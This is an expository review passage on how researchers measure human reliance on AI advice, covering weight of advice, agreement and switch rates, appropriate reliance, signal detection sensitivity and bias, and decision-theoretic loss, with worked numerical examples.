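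In the paper, "averaging" is the name for the steady strategy, in which a person gives advice a constant weight that need not be 0.5. Someone who always ignores the advice therefore counts as averaging, with a weight of 0. Averaging was the best fit in both phases for only 36 people, so it was less universal than the paper's title suggests.

The result seems to conflict with Soll and Larrick's. Love and colleagues found peaks at 0 and 1 only after truncation, which moved the 26% of weights outside that range to its ends. In Soll and Larrick's data only 4.6% fell outside, too few to account for their peaks. The slider may explain the difference, because a person who means to keep her first answer will often land slightly to one side of it, which blurs any peak at exactly 0. Love and colleagues also did not fit a model in which a person switches between declining and adopting advice, so they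 have not ruled out such mixtures. Their participants repeated one task and learned the correct answer each time, while Soll and Larrick's answered varied questions without feedback, which could leave people less sure of any one strategy.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes a bias in which people give an algorithm's prediction a constant weight, whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

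### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the person's actual weight. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. Both labels were true because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The corresponding averages were 0.37 and 0.21 when people forecast the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the advice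 labeled as human.

The researchers may have been thinking of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people forecast how well business students had done on their course. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts chose it less often than people who had not. Across five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and for 610 of them the model did better. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even people who had seen the model do better than the human were clearly less likely to choose it than the comparison group.

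These findings are compatible because people in the *Algorithm appreciation* experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues repeated one of the choices from *Algorithm Aversion* without giving participants any information about performance, and 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, while 66% preferred it to their own. People therefore seem to think well of algorithms at first and less well of them after seeing them err. They also seem to think more of their own judgment than of a stranger's.

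The difference in measures also matters. Someone whose weight of advice falls from 0.6 to 0.4 has changed her mind a little. If she has to choose one forecaster for all ten students, the same change can reverse her choice. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. They might well have averaged the two forecasts if the experiment had let them, so the choice data show which forecaster people preferred but not how strongly.

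### Advice from language models

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used data from spring 2024, in which 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw either a risky portfolio from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, and could revise their allocation. The study scored each portfolio on a line where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the risky one was 1. The two groups' final portfolios differed by 0.37 on average, which is 37% of the difference between the recommendations.

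This method improves on the usual formula, which attributes any movement toward the advice to the advice itself, even if the person simply had second thoughts. Here the advice was assigned at random, so second thoughts should have affected both groups equally. The 37% is an average across people who responded differently. About a fifth of participants changed nothing, while 95% of those who did revise moved toward the advice, covering about half the distance.

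Reliance can also fall without any visible error. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of the AI's advice as the series went on, although the advice was always sound and participants never learned whether it was right. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own judgment. The decline was smaller with an AI that sometimes gave no advice. The study measured acceptance, not weight of advice, but a fall in weight of advice could equally reflect fatigue rather than a lower opinion of the system.

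Conversations with chatbots fit the judge-advisor design less well. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (2026), participants discussed a donation with an LLM chatbot or a human advisor, or got no advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but final donations did not differ between the three groups. Some advisors, both human and AI, largely agreed with the person they were advising. The weight of advice is undefined when an advisor recommends the amount someone already planned to give, because the formula divides by the difference between the two amounts.

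### The ideal weight

Whether a weight of 0.45 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the person and the advisor are. Bednarik and Schultze derive the ideal weight for a case in which both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, and their errors are independent. If a person gives an AI's estimate the weight w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's. The variance of the final error, which is its average squared size, is:

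V = (1 − w)²σ<sub>H</sub>² + w²σ<sub>A</sub>²

Here σ<sub>H</sub> and σ<sub>A</sub> are the standard deviations of the human's and the AI's errors. V is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)σ<sub>H</sub>² + 2wσ<sub>A</sub>² = 0

w = σ<sub>H</sub>² / (σ<sub>H</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>²)

This quantifies calibrated deference, which means deferring to an AI as much as its reliability relative to one's own warrants. If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the AI's have one of 5, the ideal weight is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. The person's final error then has a standard deviation of about 4.5, lower than either achieves alone. A weight of 0.5 is too little reliance here, because it gives a standard deviation of about 5.6, which is worse than adopting the AI's estimate outright. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the ideal weight would be 0.2, and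 0.5 would be too much reliance.

People and AI systems often draw on the same evidence, so their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of ρ, V gains the term 2w(1 − w)ρσ<sub>H</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>, and the ideal becomes:

w = (σ<sub>H</sub>² − ρσ<sub>H</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>) / (σ<sub>H</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>H</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>)

With standard deviations of 10 and 5 and a correlation of 0.5, this is (100 − 25) / (125 − 50) = 1.0. The person's own estimate no longer adds anything useful, so she should adopt the AI's.

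Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that people who treat overlapping information as independent can end up worse off with an AI's advice than without it. Suppose, for example, that a person's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the AI's have a standard deviation of 10, and the two correlate at 0.5. By the formulas above, her ideal weight on the AI's advice is 0. If she assumes independence, she will use 0.2 and finish with a standard deviation of about 5.3, slightly worse than the 5 she had alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found this mistake in practice. Radiologists did not account for the correlation between their own information and an AI's predictions, and they also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own.

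A person may give the AI too little weight because she underrates the AI or because she overrates herself, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Take the independent case, where the ideal weight is 0.8. One person judges the AI correctly but thinks her own error variance is 33.3 instead of 100, so she gives the AI a weight of 33.3 / (33.3 + 25) ≈ 0.57. Another judges herself correctly but thinks the AI's error variance is 75 instead of 25, so her weight is also 100 / (100 + 75) ≈ 0.57. Love and colleagues therefore say that weight of advice captures only "relative trust", which combines trust in the machine with trust in oneself. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. People who overrate only their own information might still show an accurate opinion of the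 AI on a trust questionnaire.

Comparing weights with the ideal also changes how the algorithm appreciation results should be read. In a further experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from one random person and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. The average weights were 0.24 for the person and 0.34 for the algorithm. The ideal weight is 0.5 for one random person, since neither the participant nor the adviser is likely to be more accurate, and 314/315, or nearly 1, for an average of 314 independent, unbiased estimates. Participants therefore relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but their reliance on the algorithm was further below the ideal.

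The three phases of Love and colleagues' experiment allow a similar comparison. The first four columns of numbers below are theirs, with errors in percentage points. The last column uses the formula for independent errors, assuming that people's own errors were unbiased and normally distributed.

| Phase | Error of first estimate | Error of recommendation | Error of final estimate | Average weight of advice | Ideal weight |
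|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Second, inaccurate advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Third, accurate advice | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

People gave the advice the least weight in the second phase, the only phase in which their average weight was close to the ideal. In the first phase, they relied on it far more but still much too little, and would have halved their final error by adopting every recommendation. The bad second phase also did lasting harm. In the third phase, people's initial estimates were better than in the first phase, but their final estimates were worse because they gave equally good advice less weight.

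## Agreement rates and switch rates

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, researchers count cases instead of calculating a weight of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Researchers can also measure how often people hand over the whole decision, or how long they leave the automation on.

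| Measure | How to calculate it | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all cases | Taking the advice, and reaching the same answer alone |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer, out of cases where the first answer differed from it | Good and bad switches; persuasion and second thoughts |
| Delegation rate | Cases handed to the AI, out of all cases the person could have handed over | Confidence in the AI, and a wish to save effort |
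| Time using the automation | Minutes with the automation on, out of minutes when it was available | Close supervision and inattention |

The switch rate requires a two-step workflow, in which people answer, see the advice and answer again. In a one-step workflow, the advice appears with the case, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. Twenty of the 22 studies used two steps in at least one experiment.

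Researchers calculate the switch rate differently. Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions, while Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The second version is more informative because someone who already agrees with the AI cannot switch to its answer.

When a person delegates a decision to an AI, there is no record of what the person would have answered. *Show me the evidence* (2026) counts inappropriate delegation as overreliance, along with accepting wrong output. Asking for advice is a weaker form of reliance than delegation. In one experiment from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same man and could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did so in 26.5% of trials but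 made every decision themselves.

When the rate is based on time, the unit is a minute instead of a decision. A driver who leaves cruise control on for 45 minutes of an hour-long drive has a rate of 75%, whether she is watching the road or her phone.

### Agreement without advice

Suppose a doctor (User X) and the hospital's AI each classify 100 X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. Before seeing the AI's answers, X gets 70 right, while the AI gets 80 right. X then sees the AI's answers, keeps every answer that matches, and switches to the AI's answer in some of the other cases. A second doctor, the day consultant, starts with the same 100 answers as X but never changes any.

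| Before the advice | Cases | X's final answer matches the AI's | The consultant's final answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 |

X's agreement rate is 90%, and the switch rate is (15 + 5) / (20 + 10), or 67%. Only 20 of X's 90 agreements are due to the advice. The consultant agrees with the AI in 70% of cases even though his switch rate is zero.

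If people keep the answers they share with the AI, the two rates are related by:

agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

The match rate is the share of cases in which the person's first answer is the same as the AI's. X has a match rate of 0.70 and a switch rate of 0.67, so X's agreement rate is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.90. If a different AI matched only 40% of X's first answers, the same switch rate would produce an agreement rate of 80%. People may therefore agree more often with one system than another only because its answers are closer to those they would give anyway.

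Agreement is also high when one answer is much more common than the other. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, on a form with "no" preselected for each. Agreement with the AI was 91% in a one-step workflow and 89% in a two-step workflow. But the AI reported only 11% of the findings as present, so a radiologist who left the whole form at "no" would also have agreed with it 89% of the time.

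The switch rate avoids both problems but uses less of the data (only 30 of X's 100 cases). In *Why not both?* (2023), switch rates ranged from 34% to 50% across four ways of presenting an AI's prediction, but there were too few initial disagreements to establish that any of the rates differed.

X's switch rate also combines 15 corrections with 5 new mistakes. Someone who made 10 corrections and 10 new mistakes would have the same 67% switch rate but finish with 70 right answers instead of X's 80. Distinguishing these two people requires separate scores for good and bad switches. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on a single correct acceptance rate.

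Neither rate measures a change in confidence when a person keeps the same answer. Cao and colleagues therefore asked participants, who were looking for skin cancer in photographs, how confident they were before and after the advice. They also found that how readily people switched depended on whether they had first answered "cancer" or "benign", a difference that a single switch rate doesn't show.

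### An experiment with both workflows

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured agreement, switching and trust in the same 298 participants, who imagined working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw the grades, family background and tuition payments of 15 second-year students, and decided whether each student would graduate or was in danger of dropping out. The records came from real students, so the team knew the outcomes.

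Spillner and colleagues simulated the AI, fixing its answers in advance and making 4 of the 15 wrong (73% accuracy), because a real model would have been far more accurate than the participants. One group of 152 participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and another group of 146 gave their own answer first. About half of each group also saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. Participants did not learn whether they had been right until the end. After the last case, they filled in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire.

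On average, people agreed with the AI in 73.3% of cases. Those in the two-step workflow switched in 34.7% of initial disagreements. By the formula above, these averages imply a match rate of about 59%, so most of the agreement would have occurred without any advice. (The estimate is rough, because the 73.3% covers both workflows.)

The correlations were:

| Pair of measures | r | 95% confidence interval |
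|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate and switch rate | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 |
| Trust score and agreement rate | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Trust score and switch rate | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |

The first correlation arises partly because every switch to the AI's answer also counts as an agreement. The other two correlations mean that trust scores account for about 6% of the variation in each kind of behavior. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are separate constructs that affect each other. Their data support this, since people who said they knew more about university studies reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more.

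However, 15 cases are too few to measure one person's reliance precisely. If everyone had the same 73.3% probability of agreeing in each case, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.114 in the agreement rates, close to the actual 0.125. Chance explains somewhat less of the spread if people agree more often in some cases than in others, but it still explains much of it. The switch rate is based on even fewer decisions, about six per person. With longer tests, the correlation with trust might therefore be well above 0.25.

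The workflow had no overall effect on trust scores. Among people who saw explanations, trust was higher in the two-step workflow than in the one-step workflow (3.34 against 3.09 out of 5). Among people who saw no explanations, it was slightly lower (3.20 against 3.25). Overreliance, meaning agreement with the AI's wrong answers, was higher in the two-step workflow (regression coefficient 0.46, p = .001), with 58% higher odds of accepting a wrong answer. If people in the one-step workflow had accepted half of the wrong answers, those in the two-step workflow would have accepted about 61%.

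### Conflicting results on answering first

Spillner and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a substitute with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click before they saw the suggestion.

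When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately (p = .003). For the complete decision, which included choosing a substitute, the rates were 26% and 30%, not a clear difference. Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Buçinca and colleagues' main analysis pooled the three forcing designs. They found no significant differences among the three, but that does not establish that answering first reduces overreliance by itself. All participants in Spillner and colleagues' study saw the same 15 students, so its finding on overreliance depends on only four wrong predictions, and a different four might have given a different result.

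The number of options affects what counts as overreliance. When the AI is wrong and there are only two options, a person who makes her own mistake always agrees with it. With ten options, she may choose a different wrong answer, as Buçinca and colleagues' participants did in about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong. But this does not explain the conflict. People using the forcing designs were right in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for the others, so the forcing designs would still have done better if every wrong answer had counted as overreliance.

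In Kokje and colleagues' final experiment, however, the result reversed when shared errors were counted, meaning cases where a person independently gave the same wrong answer as the AI. The 86 participants saw the AI's answer from the start for some pairs of faces. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions in the first condition and 0.9% in the second, so answering first seems to reduce overreliance. But in another 1.92% of decisions in the second condition, the person's first answer matched the AI's wrong one, so no advice appeared. Including these raises the second figure to 2.82%. This is the right figure to compare with 2.12%, which already includes shared errors because people who see the advice from the start give no separate first answer. The AI was wrong about 7.5% of the pairs,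 so people ended up agreeing with its errors 28% of the time when they saw the advice at once and 38% when they answered first.

The conflict more likely arises because some errors are easier to notice than others. In the meal experiment, the AI's error was to miss an ingredient that was visible in the photograph. People without AI found that ingredient in 49% of these cases, and someone who has already spotted it can see that the AI missed it. By contrast, nothing in a student's record proves that a prediction is wrong. Someone who has thought hard about the record and is still unsure may welcome a second opinion, and Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of answering first made people more open to the advice. Neither study tested this explanation.

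Low stakes are a less convincing explanation. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study had nothing to lose by being wrong, but the researchers point out that bored participants would probably have kept their first answers, which would have reduced overreliance in the two-step workflow. Time pressure does seem to matter. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to sick aliens. People relied more on wrong advice if they saw it before answering than if they saw it afterwards, but only under time pressure.

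### How asking for a first answer affects reliance

Some researchers consider the first answer essential. The definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), for example, assumes that researchers have access to the person's own prediction. But asking for that prediction may change how people respond to the advice.

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's could make people less willing to change it. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who did this in a two-step workflow changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses (0.7%), or 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The researchers mention sunk costs and the discomfort of reversing a decision as possible reasons. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched in 42.9% of disagreements, and a switch was 18% less likely with each doubling of the time they had spent on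 their first answer. Commitment to that answer may explain this, but people who take longer may also have better grounds for their answer.

Asking a second time could also make people more compliant, because it hints that their first answer was wrong. The hint is especially strong if advice appears only when it contradicts that answer. Kokje and colleagues warned participants that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they had made a mistake, but participants still switched in 44% of these cases. As with weight of advice, people who simply reconsidered can be counted as persuaded. A control group that answered twice without advice would show how often people switch on their own.

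Researchers can calculate agreement in both workflows, so they can use it to check whether the workflow matters. Agreement was slightly lower in the two-step workflow for the radiologists and slightly higher for Spillner and colleagues' participants, though the second difference could be chance (p = .06). The effect of answering before seeing the advice therefore seems to depend on the task, and a switch rate from a two-step experiment may not apply to a product that shows its advice immediately.

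Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a way to estimate switching without asking for a first answer. Their participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, sometimes with an AI's suggestions on the screen and sometimes without. From the unaided answers, a statistical model estimated each person's skill and each picture's difficulty, and so how likely the person was to be right alone. Any additional agreement when the advice was present must then come from switching. Applied to average rates in a yes-or-no task, the idea reduces to:

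switch rate = (agreement with advice − match rate without advice) / (1 − match rate without advice)

For User X, this gives (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67, the same as the rate counted directly.

Tejeda and colleagues compared the model's estimates for 60 people in a one-step workflow with the switches of 75 others in a two-step workflow. In both groups, people took more advice when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when they had a more accurate AI. Final accuracy was also similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% with the three AI systems in the one-step workflow and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-step workflow. However, the pictures showed everyday objects, and participants learned the right answer after each one, so they could find out how good the AI was in either workflow.

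The method needs unaided answers to comparable cases, and its estimates are sensitive to them. If X's unaided answers had matched the AI's in 75% of cases instead of 70%, the same 90% agreement would imply a switch rate of 60%.

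## Appropriate reliance and calibration

User X, the doctor whose final answers matched the AI's on 90 of 100 X-rays, got 80 of them right, up from 70 before the advice. X would also have got 80 right by copying the AI every time. On the ten X-rays where X overruled the AI, X kept five right answers and five wrong ones. X's agreement and switch rates don't show whether X should take more of the AI's advice, less of it, or the same amount but on different X-rays.

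Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that earlier research mostly tried to get people to accept as much advice as possible. This is a problem now that AI systems take on tasks in which they make serious errors, because people who accept more advice also accept more bad advice. A doctor who accepts all of an AI's advice also can't do better than the AI, even if she notices things it misses.

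### Good switches and bad ones

Schemmer and colleagues look only at cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. They calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

X switched to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and kept the right answer in 5 of the 10 cases where only X was right. X therefore scores 0.75 for relative AI reliance and 0.50 for relative self-reliance.

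A third doctor, User W, starts with the same 100 answers as X and sees the same advice. W switches in all 20 cases where only the AI is right and in none of the 10 where only W is right. W's final answers match the AI's in 60 + 20 + 10 = 90 cases, and W's switch rate is 20/30, or 67%. Both figures match X's, but W scores 1 on both ratios and finishes with 90 right answers. In the other 10 cases, both W and the AI are wrong, so choosing between their answers cannot help.

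Underreliance (rejecting correct advice) is 1 minus relative AI reliance, or 25% for X. Overreliance (accepting wrong advice) is 1 minus relative self-reliance, or 50% for X. However, many studies measure overreliance as the share of all the AI's wrong answers that the person also gives as a final answer. By that measure, X's overreliance is 75% (15 of 20), although the advice changed only 5 of those answers and X had already made the same mistake in the other 10 cases. Even W's overreliance is 50% (10 of 20) by this measure.

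Schemmer and colleagues leave out shared answers because they see a moral difference between AI advice that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and advice that repeats her own mistake. The distinction is sound, but a hospital that employs doctors to catch the AI's errors needs to know about all 15, because a doctor who makes the same mistakes as the AI is a poor safeguard against them even if its advice never changes her mind.

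A perfect score on both ratios is rarely possible, so Schemmer and colleagues set a lower bar. They call a person's reliance appropriate if she does better with the AI than either would do alone. Provided that she keeps the answers she shares with the AI, she beats the AI when the right answers she saves outnumber the right answers she refuses:

relative self-reliance × cases where only she was right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI was right

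For X, both sides equal 5, so X falls just short. For W, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.

Neither ratio means much without the other. The day consultant, who never changes an answer, has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's advice and answered again. The AI was normally right about 86% of reviews, but the team chose reviews so that it was right about half of them. Among people who saw no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Self-reliance was high because people kept most of their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. They switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, nearly as often as they switched to right advice, so the result doesn't support the team's interpretation that people could recognize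 wrong advice.

Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9% (p = .05), while their relative self-reliance was 69.5%, not a clear change. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than increase reliance on all advice, right or wrong. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between how often participants switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice was about 7 points wider with explanations, with a standard error of roughly 6 points if the two ratios are independent.

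### Competing definitions

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten take what the reviewers call the traditional view, which considers only whether the AI and the final answer were right. Ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two take the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which considers whether the technology's influence on a decision was beneficial or harmful. The table applies all three views to X and W.

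| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | X's cases | W's cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | 10 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
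| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | 0 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

"Overreliance" can have opposite meanings in different studies. On the dominance view, a doctor who corrects her mistake after seeing the AI's answer shows "beneficial overreliance", a phrase that would be a contradiction in most other studies.

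Researchers also choose different measures. Of the 22 studies, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 underreliance. Even studies that report the same measure may calculate it differently. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that divides the harmful switches by all initial disagreements. By this formula, X's overreliance is 5/30, or 17%, instead of 50% or 75%. If the AI began to correct more of X's mistakes, there would be more disagreements to divide by, so X's overreliance would fall even if X handled wrong advice as before. If studies published the counts in each row of the table, readers could calculate whichever version they needed.

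Some definitions combine different standards in one sentence. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than people, and not relying on it where it is inaccurate "(or, ideally, whenever it is wrong)". A doctor could learn from experience that the AI is better than she is at detecting pneumonia and worse at detecting rib fractures. But to avoid relying on it whenever it is wrong, she would have to catch every error.

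### Knowing how good a system is, and knowing when it is wrong

A person's trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the system is. If a hospital's AI reads about 80% of X-rays correctly, a doctor who believes this has a calibrated view of its average reliability, but she may have no idea which X-rays it will get wrong. Telling the AI's errors from its correct readings is called discrimination, and a person can do this without being calibrated. A colleague who thinks the AI is right only half the time might still spot most of its errors.

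The AI's average accuracy can also mislead a doctor who is deciding whether to switch to its answer. The AI is right in 80% of all cases, but X also gives most of those right answers. When the AI disagrees with X, it is right in only 20 of 30 cases, so the relevant reliability is 67%.

Someone who could not tell the 30 cases apart would do best to switch in all of them, because the AI is more likely to be right in each one. That would give 80 right answers, while switching in a random 20 of the 30 would give 60 + 20 × 0.67 + 10 × 0.33, or about 77. A person can move part of the way toward numerical advice but has to choose when the answer is yes or no. A switch rate equal to the AI's reliability, here 67%, therefore does not prove good calibration.

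People can become more accurate by relying more on an AI, without getting any better at telling when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, which was right for about 75% of the cars. Some also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations. Accuracy was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% among those who saw everything.

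Mishra and colleagues use this accuracy as their main measure of appropriate reliance, so by that measure the fuller display was an improvement. But they also report how people treated right and wrong advice. With the fuller display, people followed right advice 77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%, an increase of 9.6 points. They also followed wrong advice 64.6% of the time instead of 56.2%, an increase of 8.4 points. Accuracy rose only because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong:

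0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points

If the AI had been right half the time, the same change in behavior would have raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed with each other. People then followed the AI more often, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. The extra reliance was still worthwhile in this experiment, because always following the AI would have given a score of 75%, higher than any group's.

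### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory puts a number on each of these abilities. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where a person first disagrees with the AI. The hit rate is the share of right advice that she adopts, which is the same as relative AI reliance. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that she adopts, or 1 minus relative self-reliance. Her bias, c, is calculated as in the experiment with red and green cues, and her sensitivity, d′, uses the same conversion, z:

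d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A d′ of zero means a participant adopts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means she tends to take advice, and a positive c means she tends to refuse it. X has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, so d′ is 0.67 and c is −0.34. W's hit rate of 1 and false-alarm rate of 0 would make d′ infinite, so researchers usually adjust such rates slightly before using the formula.

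On the theory's usual assumptions, the best bias for someone with X's sensitivity is about −1.03, which means taking nearly all of the advice. Adopting that bias would raise X's expected score only from 80 to 80.7. To come close to W's 90, X would have to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

Berger and colleagues reanalyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people had little ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they had a strong tendency to reject both.

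That caution reduced people's accuracy. The AI disagreed with them and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, so they gained 21 × 0.34 ≈ 7 points of accuracy and lost 13 × 0.20 ≈ 3. Switching every time would have gained them 21 − 13 = 8 points, about twice their net gain.

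Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, without the person seeing the AI's answer, and a second person breaks any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by an average of 4.45 points. The researchers attribute the advantage to both the poor discrimination of people who receive advice and their reluctance to switch. The pooled rates suggest that reluctance mattered more. Tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 for people who received advice. But their c was about −0.31, so they sided with the AI much more often.

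Which weakness matters more depends on the task. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. In a dataset on book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their bias was already close to neutral, so accepting more advice would not have helped. They could have improved substantially only through better discrimination between correct and incorrect advice.

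### What each kind of error costs

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues measure the same two weaknesses by how many points a person loses because of them. They call a person's switch rate her reliance level. They compare her score with three other scores.

The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's. For X these give 70 and 80, so the baseline is 80. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and chooses between the answers as well as that information allows. If the X-rays contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, it is 90. The third score is the best that the ideal decision-maker could achieve if she had to switch as often as the real person does. Then:

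reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's switch rate) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's switch rate − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

| Person | Switch rate | Actual score | Best score at that switch rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User X | 67% | 80 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| User W | 67% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
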